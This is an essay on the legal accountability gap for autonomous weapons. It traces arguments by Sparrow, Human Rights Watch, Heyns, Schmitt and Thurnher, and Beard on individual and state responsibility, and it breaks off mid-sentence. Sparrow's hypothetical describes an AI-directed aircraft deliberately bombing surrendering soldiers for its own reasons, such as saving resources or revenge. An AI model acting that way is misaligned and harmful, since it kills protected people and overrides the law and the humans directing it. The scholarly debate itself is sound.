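# Jack M. Beard and the Accountability Gap for Autonomous Weapons

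## The argument that no one would be responsible, 2007 to 2013

Jack M. Beard is a law professor at the University of Nebraska who writes on the law of war. In the Georgetown Journal of International Law, Beard (2014) argued that the difficulty of finding any individual culpable for what an autonomous weapon does foreshadows a more basic difficulty in holding a state responsible. He traced both difficulties to the law's requirement of human judgment. Philosophers had already debated individual culpability for some years, and campaigners and a United Nations expert had raised the problem with governments.

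### What the terms mean

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Military writers describe the operator's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and firing. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) uses the usual three categories. A weapon with a human in the loop, such as a remotely piloted drone, uses force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop picks targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop does both without human input. The last two categories are hard to separate in practice, because an operator who has no time to react, or who must watch a swarm of dozens of aircraft, cannot really override anything. Human Rights Watch counted weapons under such limited supervision as fully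 autonomous.

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict. The two rules that matter most here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. To judge whether an attack was proportionate, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances could have expected, so a count of the dead afterwards does not settle the question.

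When an attack breaks these rules, a person may be criminally liable or a state may be responsible. To convict a person, a prosecutor must prove mens rea, the state of mind the crime requires, such as intent or recklessness. Superiors can also be guilty through command responsibility if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. State responsibility is the state's own liability for breaking its international obligations. It leads to reparation, and a court can find a state in breach even if no one has stood trial.

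Two similar terms recur in the debate. The responsibility gap is the moral claim that no one can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous machine does. The accountability gap is the legal claim that existing law would leave no one answerable for unlawful harm by an autonomous weapon. Either claim could be true without the other, since a court might convict an officer who does not deserve blame, or fail to convict one who does because the prosecutor cannot prove intent.

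### Sparrow's argument about blame

The moral claim came first, in *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007). Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, asked readers to imagine that an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned and no one has confused its orders. The machine acted for reasons of its own, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or because it wanted to frighten other troops or avenge robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asked who should be charged when a machine does it.

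The question matters because Sparrow started from a premise about *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that deals with how to fight. He held that a war is just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it, above all those of civilians. He argued for this partly on grounds of respect. Killing people without anyone answering for the decision treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He also gave a reason that does not depend on Kantian ethics. If investigators cannot identify those responsible for war crimes, prosecutions become pointless, and armies will fight accordingly. Sparrow allowed that a single accidental death for which no one is to blame is only a regrettable failure to live up to the principle. A weapon breaches the principle when its nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold individuals responsible for the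 casualties, and he thought anti-personnel mines already did so.

The next premise is that when an agent acts autonomously, no one else is responsible for what it does. This follows from Sparrow's definition of autonomy, which requires that an agent's actions originate in it and reflect its own ends. The military notion of autonomy is far weaker. Sparrow had in mind machines that act on something like beliefs, desires and values, and that revise these through experience. He did not claim that such machines existed, and he said that the weapons of his day raised no ethical problem beyond those of other long-range weapons. He meant to show what would follow if engineers built the machines that some of them were promising.

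He then considered who might be held responsible. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the buyer takes on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns can make choices that its makers neither predicted nor encouraged, and the more autonomous it is, the more it can do so. He compared blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

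Sparrow considered holding the commanding officer responsible, which is the approach armed forces prefer. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and is responsible for the deaths if they do. Sparrow conceded that the same reasoning might apply to an autonomous weapon that was merely unpredictable. But such weapons are promoted for their ability to choose targets well. If the weapon is really choosing, he argued, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and at some level of autonomy it is no longer fair to punish the officer for them.

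The remaining candidate for responsibility was the machine itself. Sparrow argued that we can hold something morally responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires suffering. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up, sending shocks through its damage sensors or destroying it would not count as punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us as human suffering does. A machine that met this condition would be a moral person. Sending it to die in a soldier's place would then have no moral advantage, since its death would matter as much as the soldier's.

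The result is a machine too independent for anyone else to be responsible for what it does, but not capable enough to be responsible itself. Sparrow compared it to a child soldier. The adults who send children into battle do not fully control their decisions, but the children do not understand the moral weight of what they do and are not appropriate targets of punishment. Sparrow thought robots could easily reach this stage, but that it would be very difficult for them to advance to the point where they could be held responsible.

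Sparrow's conclusion is narrower than the slogan that no one would be responsible. An army can always name an officer and punish them. Sparrow argued that this would be unfair to the officer, but that punishing no one would be unfair to the people the weapon may kill, so deployment is unethical either way. He also doubted that a rule requiring human approval of every lethal decision would last. The manager of a large US Army robotics programme had assured him that human approval would always be required. Sparrow expected the speed of combat and the vulnerability of radio links to weaken that commitment, and once one state dropped the requirement, its rivals would have a strong reason to follow.

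The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, who applied it in 2004 to any technology that adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, so that no one can fully predict what it will do. Sparrow's gap is narrower because it depends on the machine acting for its own reasons. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, pointed out that few machines would meet this condition. Existing drones and semi-autonomous weapons do not, and neither would a robot whose software firmly limits its conduct.

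For the machines that qualify, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed "blank check" responsibility. A person of high standing, such as a president or a general, would agree in advance to take the blame for whatever the robots do, as a condition of holding the office. A ship's captain already answers for officers whose acts the captain did not cause. Because the person consents, the unfairness that troubled Sparrow disappears, and if no one will sign, no one should deploy the robots. Champagne and Tonkens likened the mechanism to scapegoating with the arbitrariness removed. The proposal gives leaders a strong motive for caution, but it cannot easily establish criminal guilt, because a court needs proof of the accused's own state of mind and a signature given before the event is a poor substitute for that proof.

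In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller denied that killer robots would open Sparrow's gap, and they used his own example of child soldiers to argue it. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. Simpson and Müller thought the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants were clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. They argued that negligence is enough for responsibility, in answer to the objection that Kony wanted the atrocities whereas an ordinary commander does not want a robot to commit any. In their view, anyone who gives a dangerous task to an agent without the competence for it is responsible for the outcome, just as an adult is who gives a learner driver the keys and stays at home.

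Simpson and Müller did find another gap, one of blameworthiness. In their example, engineers build a bridge to a required level of reliability and officials inspect it, but a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it. No one is to blame, because building a stronger bridge would have wasted resources. They argued that some robot killings would be similar, and that the moral question is then whether the weapon distributes risk fairly and whether public authorities have set the right standard for it. Sparrow had accepted that blameless accidents happen in war. The disagreement is over whether a killing by a robot can count as an accident when the robot selected the victim. For any machine now foreseeable, Simpson and Müller seem to have the stronger argument, because the machine's "choice" is the output of a system that people built, tested and decided to trust.

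### From blame to legal liability

Both replies came after the argument had spread beyond philosophy. On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons. Its main author, Bonnie Docherty, worked for both organisations. The politics blog Duck of Minerva noted on its release that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists and philosophers, had proposed a prohibition in 2010, and that the campaign group Article 36 had called for an outright ban in April 2012. Human Rights Watch was by far the most influential organisation to join them.

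In most of Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), Docherty argued that autonomous weapons could not obey IHL. To illustrate the problem with distinction, she described a mother running after her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would probably recognise that the mother was afraid and the children were playing, but a robot might detect only two armed people and a third running at it. For proportionality, she imagined an autonomous aircraft that has correctly located an enemy leader in a city. It must weigh the value of killing that leader, which changes with the course of the war, against the harm to civilians nearby, while cars come and go and a school bus may drive into the scene. She argued that both tests require human judgment that no programmer can reproduce.

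Unlawful deaths would therefore occur sooner or later, and the accountability chapter starts from that conclusion. Docherty wrote that accountability has two purposes, to deter future harm and to give victims a sense of retribution, and she examined whether holding any of four candidates responsible would achieve them.

Command responsibility is the natural way to hold military commanders liable. Docherty accepted that it would apply to a commander who knew of the danger to civilians and recklessly deployed the weapon anyway. Outside that case, she thought it would fail at each step. A commander who did not program the robot might be unable to foresee the crime. One who foresaw it in the field could not reprogram the robot in time to stop it, and afterwards there would be no subordinate to punish.

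Quoting Sparrow, she argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers for choices they could not predict. She added that under IHL a programmer would be criminally liable only for causing an unlawful act intentionally, so an honest coding error could not be prosecuted.

Strict product liability in civil law would let victims sue a manufacturer without proving fault. Docherty objected that arms makers are not usually liable for how their customers use weapons, particularly if they disclosed the risk of malfunction, and that no firm would sell a weapon under strict liability. Victims would also have to bring the case themselves, and people whom war has impoverished and displaced are unlikely to sue a foreign company in a foreign court.

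The robot's owners could destroy it or restrict its software, but this would hardly satisfy the bereaved. The threat of punishment also will not deter a machine that does not understand it.

The appeal to mens rea is the main advance on Sparrow. His unfairness argument requires a machine that chooses in some deep sense, whereas Docherty's legal argument requires only one that behaves in ways its users do not expect, as quite simple software can. The moral language that Human Rights Watch borrowed from Sparrow fits less well. The organisation defined a fully autonomous weapon by what it does without supervision, so a weapon could meet the definition and be merely unpredictable. Sparrow had granted that the officer might remain responsible for such a weapon, as with artillery.

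The exception for recklessness may also be larger than Docherty allowed. After a model of weapon has killed civilians unlawfully once, every commander who sends it out again in similar conditions has had a warning. The threat of punishment can also deter the humans who decide to deploy robots, even if, as Docherty argued, it does nothing to deter the robots themselves. A commander who expects to go to prison for a robot's conduct will think harder before deploying it, which is the effect Champagne and Tonkens were counting on. Docherty's argument still holds in a narrower but serious form. In the early uses of a new weapon, civilians could die unlawfully even though people at every stage were careful, and no prosecutor would have a case. Docherty did not consider the liability of the state that fielded the weapon.

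Human Rights Watch therefore called for a treaty prohibiting the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It also urged states to pass national laws to the same effect and begin reviewing any technology that might lead to such weapons. It wanted the ban to include weapons whose human supervisors are effectively out of the loop, though Docherty left the exact line for further study. Keeping a person in the decision, it argued, would among other things make it easier to find an individual to hold accountable. Schmitt and Thurnher called the report a scathing critique in *Out of the Loop*, and they became the leading defenders of the view that existing law was adequate.

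### The question before the United Nations

Within five months the subject had reached the Human Rights Council, a UN body made up of member states. Christof Heyns, a South African jurist, was the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns 2013; A/HRC/23/47, 9 April 2013) used the term "lethal autonomous robotics", with the same definition used here for autonomous weapons. Heyns also cautioned that autonomy in a robot is nothing like free will or moral agency, which bears directly on Sparrow's argument.

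Heyns was less certain than Human Rights Watch that such weapons must break the law. He thought a system set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with IHL, while one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. He was similarly tentative about legal responsibility. He argued that responsibility must fall on people because robots have no moral agency, but that so many people help build and deploy such a system that there is a "potential accountability gap or vacuum". He listed programmers, those who build or sell the hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon, and political leaders. Docherty's list does not include subordinates or political leaders.

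Heyns asked why a commander who can be held responsible for an autonomous human subordinate could not also be held responsible for an autonomous robot, an analogy Docherty had found inadequate. He saw a difficulty in the requirement that the commander knew or should have known. Meeting it depended on officers understanding the programming well enough to justify criminal liability, and he left open whether they would. He doubted product liability for much the same reasons as Docherty, and added that courts had hardly tested it on robots and that no single person was likely to understand how all the components interact. Citing Sparrow, he wrote that if every candidate for responsibility proved inappropriate or impractical, there would be impunity for all use of these weapons, and states should then regard them as unlawful.

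Heyns then did something that neither Sparrow nor Docherty had attempted, and suggested repairs:

- States could assign responsibility in advance, as a condition of using the weapon.
- They could install recording devices and require a review of the footage after every lethal use, whoever the victim was.
- They could split responsibility among the candidates.
- They could amend the rules on command responsibility to cover robots.
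- They could put more emphasis on the responsibility of the state as opposed to the individual, except where armed groups use the weapons.

Heyns gave these proposals a single paragraph and did not develop any of them. Recording would help most with evidence, since investigators could reconstruct a strike far better than they can from soldiers' memories, but footage of what a machine did reveals little about what its commander foresaw. Splitting responsibility suits compensation better than criminal trials, where each defendant's state of mind must still meet the legal standard. Relying on state responsibility, to which Heyns gave one sentence, avoids the problem of mens rea more directly than the other proposals.

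No remedy would have met his deepest objection. He wrote that even if the weapons complied with IHL and saved lives overall, it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, including enemy fighters. In his view, a human being should make that decision and take responsibility for it. He called this an overriding consideration, however well the technology performed.

Heyns nonetheless recommended national moratoria rather than a ban. He asked the Council to call on every state to suspend the testing, production, purchase, transfer and use of these weapons until there was an agreed international framework. He also proposed that a panel of experts from law, robotics, military operations, ethics and other fields report within a year. He was somewhat encouraged by a US Defense Department directive of November 2012, which he described as a form of moratorium. It required that commanders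 and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

States debated Heyns's report on 30 May 2013. This was the first time they had discussed autonomous weapons in an international forum, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Heyns told them that human beings should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *UN urges freeze on robot weapons*. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed that November to hold a meeting of experts on the subject in May 2014.

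## Schmitt and Thurnher's case that existing law is enough, 2012 to 2013

Two lawyers at the US Naval War College made the fullest legal defence of autonomous weapons in this period. Michael Schmitt chaired the college's international law department, and Jeffrey Thurnher, an Army officer, taught there. Both wrote in a personal capacity. Thurnher (2012) advised military commanders on these weapons in *No One at the Controls*, published that October, a month before Human Rights Watch called for a ban. Schmitt answered Human Rights Watch directly in February 2013, and in May he and Thurnher expanded that answer into *Out of the Loop*. Beard's article came out in 2014, so none of this work responds to it.

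### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Docherty had argued that autonomous weapons could not obey IHL. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, objected that this argument conflated two sets of rules. Some weapons, such as biological weapons, are unlawful per se, meaning that every use of them is illegal, even against enemy soldiers. Other weapons are lawful but can be used unlawfully, as when a soldier shoots a civilian with a rifle. Thurnher (2013), in *The Law That Applies to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, called the two sets of rules weapons law and targeting law, and wrote that an armed force must satisfy both.

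Under the two main tests in weapons law, a weapon must not cause combatants unnecessary suffering and must not be indiscriminate by nature. Autonomy doesn't affect the first test, which depends on the injury and not on who or what chose the target. A warhead filled with glass is illegal whether a pilot or a computer releases it. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if no one can aim it at a specific military target, or if no one can control its effects, as with a contagious disease.

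Schmitt's example of a weapon that passes this second test was the Scud, the inaccurate missile that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Although launching Scuds at cities was plainly illegal, the missile itself was lawful because Iraq could also have fired it at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, Schmitt and Thurnher argued that even a weapon that could not tell civilians from soldiers could be lawful, since armed forces could send it against tanks in a remote desert or launch it from warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. Such a weapon would need limits on where it could go and probably on how long it could operate. They accepted that a weapon designed to hunt people in cities would be unlawful per se if it could not distinguish civilians from combatants.

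The distinction defeats the claim that autonomous weapons are illegal as a class. It does little to answer Docherty's worry about robots in cities, because there the two sides agreed on the law and disagreed about what engineers could build. Schmitt and Thurnher listed sensors that could already detect an object's shape, speed and material or intercept its communications. They also pointed out that people make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, believing it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The example shows that keeping a human in the loop doesn't always prevent such mistakes, but it does not show that a machine could have understood the scene Docherty described, in which a frightened mother runs after children with toy guns.

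### Safeguards before and during an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher thought customary law, which binds all states, also requires a review before a new weapon's first use. US policy goes further and requires one legal review before formal development and another before fielding. For most lethal autonomous weapons, the Defense Department's 2012 directive also required approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

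In these reviews, lawyers ask whether a weapon would be illegal in its normal or expected use. They need not foresee every misuse, and they generally leave out proportionality because it depends on the circumstances of each attack. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves doubted that reviews would impede autonomous weapons as a class. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the rules on how weapons are used.

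Schmitt thought the most important of these was the duty to take precautions, which Docherty had not discussed. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target. For an autonomous weapon, this means switching on every sensor that would help and, where practical, sending a drone ahead to locate the enemy. The attacker must also choose the means likely to do least harm to civilians, so a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would work as well, with less harm to civilians and no significant risk to its operator.

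Schmitt and Thurnher also used this rule to argue against a ban. If an autonomous weapon with better sensors would kill fewer civilians than a piloted aircraft, but a treaty prohibited the weapon, the commander could lawfully send the aircraft and more civilians would die. The argument depends on engineers producing such a weapon, which they treated as a possibility no one could yet rule out. They conceded that the rule has a good deal of "elasticity", since a commander can often find a military reason why the alternative was not feasible.

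In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (April 2013), the American law professors Anderson and Waxman gave more practical reasons for opposing a ban. They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps. A scouting robot might first point out snipers to a soldier, who decides whether to fire. A later model might fire unless the soldier vetoes it, and a still later one might ask permission only when it expects civilian harm above a certain level. A treaty would have to specify at which point in this progression its ban begins.

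Trials are only one way to enforce the law of war, and Anderson and Waxman emphasized what states can do before anyone is killed. They wanted every state to conduct weapons reviews, with special scrutiny of systems that select their own targets, and they urged the United States to be less secretive about its own practice so that common standards could develop. They acknowledged that the main obstacle is that someone will probably build and sell a weapon that simply attacks whatever is shooting and cannot take account of civilians, because such a weapon is much easier to make than a lawful one. Reviews may reduce the number of unlawful deaths, but unlike trials they do not establish who was to blame, which Sparrow thought the relatives of the dead were entitled to know.

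### What a machine can calculate

Docherty had argued that no programmer could reproduce the judgment that proportionality requires. Schmitt and Thurnher replied by separating expected civilian harm from military advantage. Armed forces already estimate civilian harm with the collateral damage estimate methodology, which accounts for the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. Since the methodology relies on objective data and algorithms, they had no doubt that a machine could perform something like it. The estimate determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, not whether the attack is lawful. That officer then weighs the expected harm against the military advantage.

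Military advantage is much harder to compute because it depends on the state of the war. Destroying a command post in a strike that kills five civilians gains more early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat. A tank that is firing on friendly troops matters more than one far from the front. Schmitt and Thurnher thought machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of this kind soon.

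Schmitt and Thurnher proposed that people do the weighing in advance and give the weapon a limit. A programmer might set the maximum number of civilian deaths for destroying one tank, and they suggested that a limit of one would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If the situation did not justify even one death, the commander would not launch the weapon. More advanced systems might adjust the limit themselves, raising it for a concentration of tanks or changing it depending on whether a tank was heading towards the front. In February Schmitt had written that human operators would have to be able to adjust such limits. By May he and Thurnher also accepted a fixed limit if it was very conservative.

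On this account the machine applies a ceiling, and a person remains responsible for the proportionality decision when programming the weapon, launching it or changing its instructions remotely. Thurnher had been less confident in 2012, when he called it unclear whether a robot's own assessment could meet a standard based on what a reasonable commander would do. He suggested that a weapon should seek human approval whenever it calculated that it would exceed its limit.

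A preset limit on civilian deaths leaves a problem when the expected deaths are below it as well as above it. If a tank's crew has abandoned it and destroying it would gain almost nothing, one civilian death may be excessive, but a weapon with a limit of one might still attack. The commander has judged tanks in general, or tanks in that area, rather than the one the weapon finds. Schmitt and Thurnher would answer that the law requires reasonableness, not perfection, and that soldiers also misjudge targets under pressure. That answer is fair if the limits are low and the mission is short, but it is weaker for a weapon that spends days searching a changing battlefield.

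### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Before Human Rights Watch raised the accountability gap, Thurnher had answered the same objection from other critics. He replied that IHL does not require a human to be personally accountable for every mistake or violation on the battlefield. But states may not absolve themselves of liability for grave breaches, the most serious violations of the Geneva Conventions, so the state would probably be responsible for a breach by an autonomous weapon. He compared such a case to a sophisticated mine that explodes incorrectly and injures a civilian. He concluded that the weapon is not unlawful just because there is no person to hold accountable.

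Thurnher was right about mistakes, since the law does not treat every wrongful death in war as someone's crime. His claim is weaker for violations. Schmitt and Thurnher later noted that states have a duty to investigate possible war crimes, which fits poorly with the idea that no individual has to answer for them.

By May 2013 Thurnher had joined Schmitt in arguing, more boldly, that humans "will always be accountable" for the use of autonomous weapons. Even if no one controls a particular attack, they argued, someone programmed the weapon and someone launched it. A person who programs it to commit war crimes is accountable for them. An operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants into an area where the two mix. A superior who ordered the attack is also guilty, and one who knew of it and did nothing is liable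 under command responsibility.

These examples are convincing because the people in them intend a crime or use a weapon plainly unfit for the place. Proving that someone decided to deploy a weapon does not by itself prove mens rea. Schmitt and Thurnher use narrower wording when they discuss criminal liability, writing that "recklessness or criminal misuse" would lead to accountability, and that only those who knowingly use the weapon, and their responsible superiors, may be held accountable under the law of armed conflict.

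A harder case comes from Schmitt and Thurnher's discussion of time. Programmers may base a weapon's settings on the daily routine of an area, but routines change, so relying on the weapon becomes less reasonable the longer it operates without fresh instructions. A commander who leaves it running a day too long may have acted unreasonably, but without the intent or recklessness that a prosecutor would have to prove.

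If a weapon's settings are fixed, its designers make the crucial judgments about doubtful targets and civilian harm. Schmitt and Thurnher held that designers could be liable for war crimes only if they specifically designed the weapon to commit them. They expected the commander to understand the values built into the weapon and decide whether it would perform lawfully where it was to be used. This division of labour creates a further difficulty, because if the designers made an honest mistake that testing did not reveal, the commander could not have known of it and neither would be guilty.

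Their best answer is that the law judges an attacker by what was reasonable to expect beforehand. In Schmitt's example, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths and the strike kills fifteen. The attack is lawful as long as five deaths were not excessive. Many of the deaths that seem to fall into an accountability gap would therefore be lawful, as they would be if bombs or missiles had caused them, and there would be no crime for anyone to answer for. Commanders also can't easily protect themselves by staying ignorant, because launching a weapon without understanding its limits is itself unreasonable. Thurnher had advised them to keep autonomous weapons out of counterinsurgency wars, where fighters and civilians are hard to tell apart, and to insist on a means of recalling the weapon. A commander who ignored such advice would find it harder to claim that the deaths were unexpected.

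This deals with accidents, but not with every bad decision by a machine. Schmitt and Thurnher proposed that an autonomous weapon should hold fire whenever a reasonable human attacker with the same information would do so. Suppose a well-tested weapon instead kills a family whom its sensors clearly showed to be civilians. A soldier who fired on the same information could face a war crimes charge, but the commander made a reasonable decision hours earlier and has no guilty state of mind. Schmitt and Thurnher would probably treat the attack as a malfunction, like a missile that loses its guidance.

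The remaining answer is Thurnher's earlier one, that the state would be responsible. This avoids the problem of mens rea, but he assumed the state would have breached an obligation. If the law requires only that people act reasonably, and everyone involved did, it is unclear which obligation the state has breached.

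## Beard's 2014 argument, from individual guilt to state responsibility

Thurnher had expected the state to answer for an autonomous weapon's violations even when no individual could. Beard thought holding the state responsible would be harder than it might seem. In *Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibilities* (2014), he argued that the more autonomous a weapon is, the further its decisions are from anyone who could exercise the human judgment that the rules protecting civilians depend on.

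Beard came to the subject as a government lawyer. He spent fourteen years as Associate Deputy General Counsel for international affairs at the Department of Defense, where his work included arms control agreements and the removal of nuclear weapons from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, according to Nebraska Law's *Jack M. Beard*. He was also an officer in the Army's legal corps. He taught at UCLA for more than five years before moving to Nebraska in 2011, according to *Professor Jack Beard* (Schaefer, 2025), a tribute on his retirement from teaching. He had therefore left the Pentagon well before it issued the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons that he discusses in the article.

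### Who could be convicted

To illustrate the article's argument, suppose an officer releases an armed ground robot to hunt enemy fighters in farmland at the edge of a town. According to intelligence reports, the civilians have left, and the robot has passed its tests. Four hours later it comes across six people digging an irrigation ditch, classifies their spades as rifles and kills them. Engineers find no broken part, and no one had told the robot to attack farmers.

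The makers and programmers would be guilty if they had designed the robot to kill civilians, but here they made an honest mistake, perhaps years earlier and in peacetime. A prosecutor might charge them with aiding and abetting, which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) discussed in its 2004 appeal judgment on Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. Help given before the crime and far from the scene can count, as long as it has a substantial effect. But the helper must know that the help assists a crime, or at least be aware that one of several crimes will probably follow. The programmers know only that their software will help to kill people, which is lawful in war if those people are fighters. The charge also requires that someone else committed a crime, so the prosecutor would again have to find a guilty person on the battlefield.

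Beard wrote that recklessness can be enough to convict the officer of a war crime, but negligence cannot. The American Model Penal Code, which the ICTY judges quoted, defines recklessness as the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A prosecutor would have a case if the officer had read a test report showing that the robot often mistakes tools for rifles, and released the robot beside a farming town anyway. An officer who never opened the report, and so did not know of the risk, was careless but probably did not commit a war crime. Convicting the officer may be harder still at the International Criminal Court, because its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, normally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have generally read this to exclude recklessness.

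Blaškić's trial judges had held that anyone who orders an act, knowing of and accepting a risk of crimes, is guilty of ordering those crimes. The ICTY appeal judges rejected this test because violations are always possible in war, so it would make any commander who gave an order a criminal. They required awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime would follow. A colonel who ordered the officer to release the robot, knowing only that it occasionally makes mistakes, would not meet that standard.

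Beard cited this ruling in his discussion of command responsibility, but it doesn't quite apply there because the judges were defining the state of mind for *ordering* a crime. Command responsibility covers crimes that a superior did not order, and for those the tribunals ask whether the superior knew or had reason to know of them. The Rwanda tribunal explained in a 2002 judgment that general information giving the superior notice of "possible unlawful acts" by subordinates is enough to establish reason to know. The judgment is excerpted in *Had reason to know standard*, an entry in the case-law database of the IRMCT, the successor to both tribunals. Such notice is easier to prove than awareness of a substantial likelihood, so Beard's use of Blaškić makes this part of the prosecutor's task look harder than it is.

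His other authority, the Čelebići case about a prison camp in Bosnia, fits better. The appeal judges held in 2001 that superiors are not liable merely because they failed to seek out information. A colonel who received the damning test report therefore risks liability, but one who never received it does not. Beard noted that the Rome Statute is stricter because it also covers military commanders who "should have known". A colonel who had not asked for the report would have less protection under the statute. However, the United States, Russia, China and Israel are not parties to it.

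Even the stricter "should have known" standard does not make the colonel in this example liable, because command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. The officer was at most careless, and the robot cannot commit a crime because it has no state of mind.

Joint criminal enterprise was developed for crimes that involve many people, but it would not help the prosecutor here. Under this doctrine, members of a group with a common criminal purpose can be guilty of what other members do. They can even be guilty of a crime outside the plan if it was a foreseeable possibility and they willingly took the risk, which is a much lower threshold than a substantial likelihood. But the ICTY judges explained in the Blaškić appeal that this lower threshold applies only to people who already intend to further the criminal purpose. The common purpose of the programmers, the officer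 and the colonel is to defeat the enemy, which is not a crime. The doctrine would help to convict a group that had set out to terrorise the town, but the prosecutor would have little need of it in that case.

The remaining candidate for criminal responsibility is the robot itself. Beard drew on Sparrow's argument that punishing a machine makes no sense, but set aside Sparrow's moral argument that it would be unfair to blame anyone else. The legal obstacle to prosecuting a robot is simpler, because war crimes require mens rea and the international criminal courts try only human beings.

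Up to this point Beard largely shares Docherty's doubts about liability. The example is deliberately hard, since there could have been a defendant if the officer had received a single earlier warning. The gap in individual accountability is real, but militaries have a good deal of control over which warnings reach each person.

### From the individual to the state

This matters to the state, even though it can be responsible without mens rea, because a criminal court and a court judging the state would both examine the decision to attack. In Beard's account, distinction and proportionality are judged by what a reasonable commander would have decided on the information available. If a soldier had shot the six farmers, a court could ask what the soldier saw and whether a reasonable person would have fired.

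In the robot's case, software made the decision to fire on the six people. Beard argued that a machine cannot be the reasonable commander in law, however well it performs. To assess a human decision, a court must go back four hours, to when the officer chose to release the robot into farmland that intelligence reports described as empty. That choice was reasonable, but it was only about where to send the robot, and no human decided whether to attack the people there.

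This is why Beard placed weapons on a continuum of autonomy and thought that the difficulty grows with autonomy. The operator of a remotely piloted drone decides whether to attack a particular person or vehicle. Someone who launches a weapon to search an area for an hour decides whether to attack a type of target in a place they probably know something about. As the search area and time increase, the human decision becomes more general, and a court can learn less from it about whether the eventual attack was lawful.

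Thurnher had called proportionality a human "judgment call" when advising commanders how to use autonomous weapons. Beard used the remark to argue for a restriction on the weapons themselves: if the law calls for human judgment, a state cannot hand that judgment to a machine. This challenges Schmitt and Thurnher's preset limit on civilian deaths. Setting such a limit might count as human judgment about a column of tanks on a known road, but hardly about whatever a robot meets during a long search.

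Beard accepted Schmitt's distinction between unlawful weapons and unlawful uses, and he applied his limit to particular uses. He did not conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful per se, and on that point he disagreed with Human Rights Watch. The robot that killed the farmers might be lawful against armoured vehicles in an uninhabited desert, because the person releasing it there could make nearly all the necessary judgments beforehand.

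The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that navies have used for decades, shows what he had in mind. It is mounted on warships to destroy incoming missiles in the last seconds before impact. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires without waiting for a person, so it meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Beard thought that human judgment still enters through its placement and mission. It stays on the ship, and its task is to shoot at fast objects coming towards it. The crew decides when to turn it on, and can consider whether airliners or friendly aircraft are nearby. These choices settle almost everything that distinction and proportionality require before the missile appears.

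None of this is true of the robot in the farmland. It moves, so no one knows exactly where it will be when it fires. It looks for people, who are much harder to classify than missiles and may be civilians. The comparison also shows that Beard was troubled by how much of the legal decision remains open after the human's part in it ends, not by speed. The Phalanx reacts faster than any human could, while the robot might have had several minutes to watch the farmers dig.

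### The Pentagon directive as evidence

Beard believed that states were already beginning to accept this limit. He wrote that access to effective human judgment appeared to be "emerging as the deciding factor" in practical restrictions on the most advanced autonomous weapons. An important piece of evidence was Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which the US Department of Defense issued two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), it was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons.

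Alongside its general requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive left three kinds of use to the ordinary approval process:

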